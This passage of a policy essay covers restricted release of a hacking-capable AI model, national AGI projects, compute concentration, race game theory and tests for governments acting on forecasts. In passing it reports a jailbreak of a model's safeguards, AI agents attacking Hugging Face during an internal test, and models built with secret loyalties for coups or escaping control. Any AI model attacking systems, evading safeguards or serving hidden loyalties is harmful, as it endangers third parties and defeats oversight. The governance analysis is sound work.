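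Schneier and Lie worry most about specialised software, such as the programs in medical devices and factories. An attacker who knows the field could use Mythos Preview very effectively, while Anthropic's engineers wouldn't know where to look. Schneier and Lie therefore want wider access for academics and specialists. Wider access also gives thieves and careless users more opportunities, so it makes most sense for people who can show expertise and good security. Anthropic moved in this direction, adding power, water and healthcare organisations in June and opening three tiers of access to qualifying security professionals in October.

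The company also decided for itself when to end the restriction. In its 2 June statement, it said it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later with safeguards it considered adequate, and Amazon researchers soon found a way around them. Epoch AI's review came out on 11 June, two days after the release, too late to influence the original restriction or the decision to relax it.

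Restricting users also does not prevent accidents inside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports giving defenders advanced AI during what it calls a "defender's window", before attackers have the same abilities. But the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began in an internal test, with no outside customer involved.

### Ways to check a secret claim

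Reviewers with clearance could examine evidence that the public can't see. The main weakness of this arrangement showed in the *Progressive* case, where the lawyers read the government's evidence but couldn't tell their own clients what was wrong with it. Reviewers therefore need the right to publish a conclusion, even if they can't publish the evidence. METR published such a conclusion when it estimated Anthropic's rate of progress from material that the company redacted. Reviewers also need to see everything relevant, and somebody other than the organisation under review should choose them.

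*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes stationing independent examiners inside AI companies, as regulators already do at large banks and nuclear plants. It also proposes that the government publish, within six months, a scale of hazards with the safeguards required at each level. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue for limits on development that outsiders can verify and audit. A public scale would be especially useful because people could debate the rule even when they couldn't see how examiners had applied it to a particular model.

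Delayed publication suits dangers that people can fix. Security researchers usually disclose a software flaw 90 days after they find it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available. A government could handle its orders the same way, publishing each one after 90 days unless an official explains to a court why the danger remains. This wouldn't work for a weapon design that stays dangerous for decades.

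Legislatures can also demand reports. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a closed project should report at regular intervals, whenever it scales up computation past a threshold, and whenever it detects a worrying ability. It also proposes formal ways to dissent and stronger whistleblower protection, which matter because managers can leave bad news out of a report. Congress could require the same of companies and agencies that restrict access to AI.

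Legislators would then have to read the reports. Before Congress voted on the Iraq war in October 2002, its members could read the full classified estimate of Iraq's weapons, including the State Department's dissent. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary.

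## National AI projects and concentrated computing power

Export controls and secrecy can protect a lead in AI, but they can't create one. Some people therefore want the state to back a few enormous AI projects. They usually argue in four steps:

1. AGI is only a few years away.
2. The first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage.
3. Building it takes a vast amount of compute.
4. The government must therefore back a small number of very large efforts.

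### Evidence for each step

METR's measurements and the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts have made the claim that AGI is near much easier to defend than it was in 2024. If these forecasts are wrong by decades, a crash programme will mostly buy chips that wear out before anyone can build AGI with them.

There is less evidence for a lasting advantage. Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But the size of the gap depends on the test. In the July 2026 hacking tests, the strongest American models were still far ahead of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

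A short lead might still be decisive if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a country is six months ahead when its AI starts doing the research ten times as fast. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old rate. But the rival then speeds up too and stays six months behind, so the leader keeps its advantage only if it does something irreversible in the meantime, such as disabling the rival's project. Nobody knows whether that would work. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, but the Soviet Union still built its own bomb.

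Compute clearly matters for being first. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of staying at the frontier rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Followers need less compute, because better methods keep reducing the amount a given result requires. If somebody found a way to build AGI with a hundredth of the compute, a giant project would lose its main advantage.

The last step doesn't follow even if the other three are true. According to Epoch AI, AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. AI companies are more likely to need the government for protection against foreign spies or faster permits for power plants than for cash. The argument also relies on an unstated premise that the winner will be able to control what it builds.

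### Plans, money and machines

| Project | Plan | Money | Built so far | Mentions AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission's proposal, 2024 | A crash programme to acquire AGI | None | Nothing | Yes, as the goal |
| Aschenbrenner's government project, 2024 | The state takes charge of AGI development by about 2028 | None | Nothing | Yes, as the goal |
| Stargate, 2025 | $500 billion of data centres in four years | Private investment, debt and leases | One campus partly running since 2025, others under construction | Yes, in passing |
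| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Double American scientific productivity within a decade | Over $5 billion from agencies, and $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners | One new supercomputer; 297 research projects selected | No |
| EU AI gigafactories, 2025 | Up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each | A planned €20 billion, public and private | 76 expressions of interest by June 2025 | Yes, in passing |

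In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies and the highest priority in defence purchasing. Congress has not created the programme. The Commission assumed that China was racing too, but Brookings' findings call that into question.

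Aschenbrenner's version was partly a forecast that the government would step in by 2027 or 2028, as AGI came close, and that the leading companies would merge into a national project or work for it as contractors. He thought a single cluster of chips might cost $1 trillion by 2030 and draw 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production. He also argued that a start-up shouldn't control a weapon this important outside the military chain of command. So far the government has tested, restricted and threatened AI companies, but they still decide what to build.

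OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, with a target of $500 billion in private investment. Eighteen months later, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) reported that the partners still had to prove they could turn the plan into infrastructure.

Construction of some of that infrastructure is well under way at Stargate Frontier, a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, according to Thomas (2026) in *Texas Clears the Way*. In November the state permitted 620 gas engines to power it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that another campus will have the computing power of 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by late 2028, nearly three times what OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. OpenAI has also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus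 from SoftBank's SB Energy*. A lease is a firmer commitment than an announcement, but OpenAI can't train models at the campus until the chips are installed.

President Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission in November 2025 calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). The order doesn't mention AGI, and its goal of faster science would be worth pursuing even if AGI never arrived. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) describes the mission as a way to harness "Super Intelligence", but only because of September's renaming order. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found that some agencies hadn't adopted the new term.

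Genesis has far less funding than the comparison suggests. Scientific American noted that the order set no budget and came amid large cuts to research grants. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in 2027, roughly what the AI industry spends on equipment in four hours. By late November, Congress had passed no 2027 funding for Genesis.

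The department is still awarding grants, including $159 million announced in October (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). The mission's director, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department's accounts are worth checking on this point, because managers of a well-known project with a small budget have an obvious temptation to draw on other programs' funds.

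In its plan for gigafactories, the European Commission mentions that leading models are heading toward AGI, but it argues mainly from competitiveness and dependence on foreign suppliers. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, all five sites together would provide the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s, which is less than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski think that countries with little existing capability can't train models at the leaders' pace and would do better to make sure they can run models on their own hardware.

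### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined American and Chinese share of the compute behind frontier models at about 90%.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, so chip owners such as Microsoft and Amazon have some power over both companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents.

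| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

A forecast of AGI can concentrate compute in several ways. Subsidies tend to go to companies that can already build on a large scale. Electricity is scarce in the short run, so officials who consider a data centre vital to the nation may connect it before other customers, or use emergency powers such as those of 2025 to speed up its power supply. Data centres in Texas now have permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas power, nearly 14 times OpenAI's total power use at the end of 2025.

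Licensing can increase or reduce the concentration of computing power. If a licence costs $10 million, it adds 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 1% to a run costing $1 billion. A threshold that exempts the smaller run protects small developers, but it also gives them a reason to stay small. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes an extreme case, in which the president uses the Defense Production Act to direct so much compute to a government project that nobody else can train a frontier model. It is uncertain whether the courts would allow this.

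The largest barrier is probably the cost of keeping up. If costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, a company that can match the leaders today will need 8 to 43 times as much money to match them in three years.

Belief in AGI isn't the only reason for buying so much compute. OpenAI has about a billion users, and Epoch AI estimates that serving them took around half of its compute in 2025, a larger share than in 2024. A company that cared only about reaching AGI first would presumably have moved compute towards research. Epoch AI also thinks most AI compute is probably outside the frontier developers, though their share may grow greatly within a few years.

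### The German bomb

The original Manhattan Project is a good test of the race argument, because we know what the rival was doing. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of a new type of bomb and of signs that Germany was working on uranium. The fear was reasonable, but the German army gave up on a wartime bomb early in 1942, several months before the Americans bought the land for their first big uranium plants.

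The Americans didn't know this, and sent a unit called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to building one. Some officials suspected a trick. In April 1945 Alsos found the main German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch.

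The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the original reason for it had gone, and he is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence and should use it. Rotblat's example suggests that they have to use it together, since the project continued after he left.

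By then the project had other justifications. Two months before Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. Money mattered too. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring relentless investigation. The fear of Germany was not simply a pretext, but the project easily continued without it, partly because nobody had decided in advance what discovery would be a reason to stop.

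A national AGI project could avoid this mistake by stating at the start what it would do if its rival turned out to have no comparable project. It would also need its own version of Alsos, which should report to Congress as well as to the project's managers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* makes the related recommendation that leaders should remain able to abandon a rapid push for AGI if they find they can't build it safely.

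The historian Adam Tooze distrusts the comparison altogether. He argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people use historical analogies because they are quietly reassuring, since governments managed the nuclear arms race and the West won the Cold War. That is a fair warning about how those rivalries ended, but the record of 1944 isn't reassuring at all.

### When racing makes sense

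The earlier example of countries A and B looked only at A's choices. Now suppose B also chooses whether to race or hold back. As before, the country that builds superintelligence first and controls it gains 100, the other loses 100, and both lose 1,000 if nobody can control it. The chance of losing control is 2% if one country builds alone and 5% if both race, because racing countries are less careful. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

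| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −118, B: 78 |
| A races | A: 78, B: −118 | A: −50, B: −50 |

If B holds back, A gets 78 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −50 by racing and −118 by holding back. So A should race whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and get −50 each, when they would each have got 0 if both had held back.

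This result depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Suppose the chance of losing control is 10% for a lone builder and 15% in a race. Racing alone is now worth −10, so A would prefer to hold back if it were sure that B would too. But if B races, A still does better by racing (−150) than by holding back (−190). A should therefore hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that B will. Inspections that raise A's confidence from 60% to 90% would change its decision.

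In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think superintelligence creates one. They argue that the assumptions used to justify a race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, a rival has a reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds. Developers may also lose control of a system that powerful. If they keep control, the winning government may gain enough power over its own citizens to end democracy. They conclude that cooperation is possible and in each country's interest.

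The argument works only for leaders who take the danger seriously. In the example, racing alone stops being attractive once a lone builder's chance of losing control exceeds about 9%. A president who estimates that chance at 2% still faces the situation in the table above, where each side has a reason to break an agreement and only enforcement can help. Much therefore depends on evidence that convinces both governments of how hard advanced AI is to control.

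The reason to race can also disappear if coming second does little harm. If the winner gains only 10, the loser loses only 10, and the risks are the original 2% and 5%, a country does better by holding back whatever the other does. The claim about a lasting advantage therefore deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets.

Supporters of a national project reply that rivals may build superintelligence anyway. In the first two examples, they are right that A shouldn't stop alone if B is going to race, but this doesn't justify declaring a race before finding out what B is doing, or refusing to negotiate. However, knowing more about each other's progress can make a race more dangerous, according to a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, teams can move faster by neglecting safety, so a team that sees it is slightly behind has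 a strong reason to take risks. Inspections are therefore safest as part of an agreement to slow down.

Belief in a race can also weaken rules at home. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose to China. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it holds only if speed produces a durable lead, regulation slows companies down substantially, and the lead is worth more to national security than the safeguards.

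Abiri's argument against the durable lead is the strongest of the three, though it is uncertain how to measure such a lead. The argument that good regulation often helps innovation relies heavily on studies of environmental rules, and findings about car exhaust rules may not apply well to a 60-day wait between AI models. But people who want to remove safeguards have the same problem, because they would need to show how many months a particular rule delays AI development and what the country would gain from those months.

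### One project or several

A single national project might be easier to protect than several companies. Suppose five companies have similar models, and each has a 10% chance per year of losing its weights to spies. The chance that at least one does is 41%. A single project with the same security would face a 10% chance. Spies would concentrate on it, but the country would still be better off unless that raised the chance above 41%. Intelligence agencies could also help protect a government project, and RAND thinks companies may need such help to keep out the most capable states.

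The same concentration makes abuse of power easier. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who may refuse. If AI can do their work, a small group may no longer need them. Davidson and colleagues worry most about AI systems that are loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties that developers build into a model, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. A project with no domestic competitor would make all of these more dangerous, because nobody outside it would have a comparable AI to detect or resist a plot.

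They recommend giving several institutions access to the best AI, auditing models for hidden loyalties and training them to refuse illegal orders. Wider access means more opportunities for theft, so these measures partly conflict with the case for one secure site. The conflict would be smaller if Congress, the courts and outside auditors could use a model on protected computers without receiving its weights.

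The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy can mislead, but she finds a useful warning in it. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies with an American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. The harm from releasing a model would come later and through other people's misuse, but in both cases one person can make a decision that affects millions. Nationalising AI wouldn't solve this if it only moved the decision from several company heads to the president.

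*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* therefore proposes a board of technical experts whose approval the project would need before training a new model or giving one wider permissions. Congress would have to give the board that authority by law. The project would also have to pause at set checkpoints until its staff could show that it was safe to continue, and would need a plan for responding to an attempted power grab by insiders. Neither the Commission's recommendation nor Aschenbrenner's essay includes a board that could overrule the project's leaders. Such a board would be much easier to create before the project had a powerful AI than afterwards.

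## Testing and contesting claims about the future

American officials eventually learned from investigators that Germany had no bomb project worth racing and that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons. Nobody can check a predicted danger in the same way once the government has acted to prevent it. If officials restrict a technology and no disaster follows, supporters will credit the restriction and critics will say there was never any danger.

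People often call this the prevention paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used that name in 1981 for a different idea, that most cases of a disease come from the many people at low or moderate risk, not from the few at high risk.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that if it is real, it will certainly cause a disaster this year unless someone acts. The year then passes without a disaster.

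| Measure taken | Chance that the danger was real, after a quiet year |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One that stops half of such disasters | 33% |
| One that stops 90% of them | 47% |

When officials take a very effective measure against a predicted danger, they learn almost nothing from a quiet year about whether the danger was real. A quiet year would have proved the danger imaginary only if they had taken no measure. Researchers avoided this problem with HPV vaccination by comparing vaccinated women with unvaccinated ones. A national policy rarely has a comparison group, so people have to check each step by which the danger was supposed to arise.

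### Missiles, ozone and the year 2000

| Case | Prediction | Response | What people learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | The Soviet Union could have 100 long-range missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later | The United States expanded its own missile programmes | The Soviet Union had about four |
| Ozone depletion, from 1974 | Gases called CFCs would destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light | Governments agreed to halve CFC production, and later to end it | The ozone layer is slowly recovering |
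| Year 2000 problem | Computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail | Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs | There were few serious failures, even in some countries that did much less |

The missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead over the United States in missiles, was a false alarm. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American estimates of its missile force rose quickly, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap. President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no sign of such a force, but he kept them secret to protect the flights. The Soviets were already tracking the planes, so the secrecy mainly kept the information from American voters. General Curtis LeMay argued that the missiles were in places the planes hadn't photographed. Satellites then photographed those places, and in February 1961 the new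 defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that any gap favoured the United States.

American policy can't explain the missing missiles, because the expansion had barely begun when the satellites took their pictures. The Soviets had decided not to build many of their first long-range rocket, which could take 20 hours to prepare for launch. But a month after McNamara's remark, Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman missiles. The build-up didn't depend on the gap he had used to argue for it, because there was a separate case for these weapons: they were hard to destroy in a surprise attack.

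With ozone, scientists could check the steps between emissions and harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs from spray cans and refrigerators would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had finished working out what caused the hole. CFC production then fell, chlorine in the atmosphere peaked in the 1990s, and ozone has started to recover. In a NASA simulation of a world without the treaty, two-thirds of the ozone layer is gone by 2065. The chlorine measurements are evidence that the danger was real, even though people no longer talk about it.

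Engineers could test for the year 2000 problem in advance by setting the clock forward on a copy of a system and seeing what broke. They found many real faults but missed a few, including one in a Sheffield hospital computer that miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of Down's syndrome. But Italy and Russia spent far less on repairs than the United States and also had little trouble. This suggests that some of the American money was wasted, but it doesn't prove that the effort was unnecessary, because both countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that foreign software companies had already made.

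### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that predictions about AGI are "nearly impossible to verify in the present" because the promised transformation of civilisation has no definite date. This "deep hype" therefore attracts money and attention for much longer than ordinary hype, which forms around a product and fades when the product disappoints.

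Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine areas of uncertainty that sustain hype about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Promoters fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that people take to be real because scientists and companies present them. Warnings of extinction sustain the hype as well as promises of abundance do, because they make company leaders look like humanity's guardians. AGI also has to seem close enough to justify immediate investment but far enough away that nobody has to deliver it yet.

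Parts of the deep hype theory are convincing. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system that earns at least $100 billion in profit, which is an odd way to define intelligence. Promises that AGI will end scarcity or help people colonise the galaxy have no deadline, so no one can declare them broken. But the evidence is a selection of public statements, which can show what company leaders said but not why investors believed them. The theory is also hard to test, because if hope, fear, early dates and late dates are all signs of deep hype, almost anything a company leader says about AGI will confirm it.

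Some of the predictions can be checked, including one that Belsunces Gonçalves uses to show how widely they vary. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. One outcome can't show whether 50% was the right probability, but the date is close and has not changed.

### How AI forecasts have turned out

In October, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

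| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
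| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. This fits poorly with the theory of deep hype, because the people with the most to gain from exaggeration were among the most accurate.

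The scoring has limits. Todd argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result supports his earlier view, although he also reports his own errors. The questions also overlap, because a model that is better at mathematics will probably be better at programming and earn more money. The five surprises therefore amount to fewer than five independent pieces of evidence. And most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on GDP or employment. Such economic effects are closer to what deep hype promises than test scores are.

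Forecasts of AGI itself are much further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed in April and May. Because "AGI" is a vague term, the institute defined it strictly. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. For this question, AGI exists once more than half of the panel agrees that a system meets this standard.

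The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The experts' forecast reaches an even chance overall around 2057, about halfway between their median of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065, because their conditional probability has to reach 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8).

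Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, thirty years before the panel's forecast. Much of the difference comes from the panel's definition, which requires AI to meet the standard in every occupation. If there were 100 occupations and AI had an independent 99% chance of meeting the standard in each, it would have only a 37% chance of meeting it in all of them. A system could take over AI research decades before it satisfied the panel's definition, though the gap could be only a year or two if AI research then sped up enough.

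The panel may also have underestimated the pace of AI progress. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected the 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a measurement of just over three hours while the survey was still open.

### Why a good forecast isn't enough

Suppose officials want to restrict an AI model because they are 90% sure that it will be able to attack power grids within a year. If it can, there is a 20% chance that someone will use it that way, and the restriction would prevent one such attack in ten. The chance that the restriction prevents an attack is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.8%. Becoming certain about the model's abilities would raise this only to 2%, while finding a restriction that prevented half of such attacks would raise it to 9%.

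A correct forecast of what AI will be able to do can still be a weak argument for granting a particular power. The argument also needs estimates of how people will use the ability, how much the power would help and what it would cost. Those estimates are usually much rougher, because there is no benchmark for them.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert thinks an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity is unlikely even if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, with a 5% chance by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 1% and 2%. A 10% chance of a disaster on that scale justifies a great deal of effort to prevent it, but the forecast doesn't show which measures would help.

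If progress is rapid, the same experts give roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That risk is a reason to limit any new powers a government seeks by citing rapid progress.

### Seven tests for anticipatory power

The three historical cases suggest questions to ask before giving officials power to act on a predicted danger. The table applies these questions to the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

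| Test | Why it matters | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Is the prediction dated and checkable? | Engineers could test for year 2000 faults in advance | No. Officials cited a risk, but no date, user or probability |
| Are the reasons public? | In 1960 voters couldn't see the evidence about Soviet missiles | No, not when it took effect |
| Does the measure fit the danger? | The Montreal Protocol limited the gases that did the damage | Poorly. It applied to foreigners, but an American could use the same jailbreak |
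| Does it expire? | Emergency powers often outlast the emergency | Apparently not, though officials lifted it after 18 days |
| Does anyone independent review it? | Officials who want a power may judge their own evidence too kindly | No. There was no interagency review, and no court ruled before it ended |
| Do we know who bears the cost? | People easily approve of costs that fall on others | Only afterwards: customers, allies and foreign staff |
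| Would the opposite forecast have justified the same measure? | Kennedy's build-up continued after the gap had disappeared | No, which counts in the order's favour |

The order does badly on most of these tests, and officials could have obtained better evidence. In its statement that day, Anthropic said that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part in thousands of hours of testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Officials therefore had earlier results to compare with the new report. They could have published a narrow claim, such as that the jailbreak let Fable 5 do something no other public model could, and asked the British institute to check it. Anthropic's own tests later contradicted that claim, but an independent result would have been more credible. Publishing reasons would also have helped outsiders tell whether the order was a security measure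 or a punishment.

In the officials' defense, they seem to have sought a voluntary withdrawal first, and they ended the order once Anthropic had fixed the weakness, which suggests that they cared about the weakness. An urgent order can't pass every test on its first day, but it could still expire after 14 days unless officials had published their reasons and an outside body had checked the evidence.

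Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that after the dispute, Anthropic plans to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. This may help in a future dispute, because officials could reserve suspensions for jailbreaks above a stated level. Someone other than the companies would have to assign the scores, since a company could otherwise keep its own product on sale by grading a flaw as minor.

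The last test identifies people who claim to rely on a prediction but would want the same thing without it. It shouldn't count against a hospital generator, which is worth buying under almost any forecast, because its supporters don't need to predict a cyberattack to defend it. By contrast, someone might argue that chip controls are urgent because China is close behind, and a year later that they are working because China is far behind. Those claims could both be true, but a person who would accept either as proof isn't relying on the evidence. Hegseth's threats to Anthropic are a clearer case, since he made the same demand whether the company was a security risk or essential to security.

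### Contesting a future

Anderson suggests that people who distrust an official prediction can offer alternative futures as well as look for errors, so that the government's chosen future doesn't seem like the only one possible. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) show why this matters for AI by comparing three texts: one from a group that fears extinction, one from an investor who wants faster progress, and one from researchers concerned with present harms. The first leads to central control and the second to deregulation. The third makes room for communities to refuse a technology, but Oldenburg and Papyshev think that some scholars of present harms see those harms as so deeply embedded that reform looks futile.

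They argue that each story narrows the policies people consider. That is plausible, but three texts can't show that any legislator was influenced, and a narrow focus may be justified. If a system could escape control permanently, halting it would deserve most of the attention. Alternative futures should therefore face the same tests as official ones. For instance, someone who expects AI to spread slowly could predict what share of companies will have handed important decisions to it by 2028, and say what result would prove them wrong.

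Adams, Murphy and Clarke ask for accountability to anticipation, which means that people should answer for how their predictions affect others in the present. A forecaster whose estimate supports an order restricting exports could be asked who will lose access under it, and could report publicly if the danger doesn't appear. The AI Futures forecasters already publish their revisions, but governments rarely do.

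Members of the public can also take part directly. In November 2023, while ministers and company heads discussed the dangers of advanced AI at Bletchley Park, the British campaign group Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI. It recruited 11 people by lottery to broadly reflect the population of England. They attended talks, questioned experts and, with the help of facilitators, agreed to recommend a global body to govern AI that included citizens, training for people whose work would change, and a continuing national conversation. Eleven people are too few to measure public opinion, and the government didn't have to respond. Still, the panel took the global danger seriously while also considering jobs.

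A larger exercise that year had a more direct effect but involved less deliberation. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes online, without meeting to discuss them. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles that won broad support. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles, and was about as good at language and mathematics. But Anthropic had set the question and decided how to use the answers.

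Neither group could have worked out when AGI will arrive. A panel is better suited to deciding which losses are acceptable and who should bear them. It would have more influence if a minister had to reply to it before renewing an emergency power.

### Inaction also rests on a forecast

Supporters of strong measures can object that all these tests apply only to people who want to act, even though doing nothing is also a bet on the future. Sunstein made a similar point about precaution. A government that refused to limit CFCs in 1987 would have been betting that the ozone layer could withstand continued emissions. The ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress considered in 2025 rested on the assumption that no state would need such rules before 2035, yet many forecasts made that year were badly wrong within 18 months.

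The objection is right about forecasts. Opponents of a measure should also make dated predictions, give their reasons, and identify who will be harmed if they are mistaken. But an official who uses a legal power immediately takes something from particular people, so the official owes them an explanation that a private sceptic does not owe. It also matters which mistake people could undo. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule in a day, so an unnecessary rule of that kind would have done little lasting harm. Nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control over AI, and a surveillance system might be nearly as hard to remove once a government depended on it.

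One compromise is to agree in advance on an event that would trigger a measure, so that sceptics don't have to accept the forecast and supporters don't have to restart the argument when the event happens. The event has to be defined exactly. In a survey that closed on 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The Commerce Department issued its order two days after the survey closed, but the institute didn't count it because Anthropic had already released the models.
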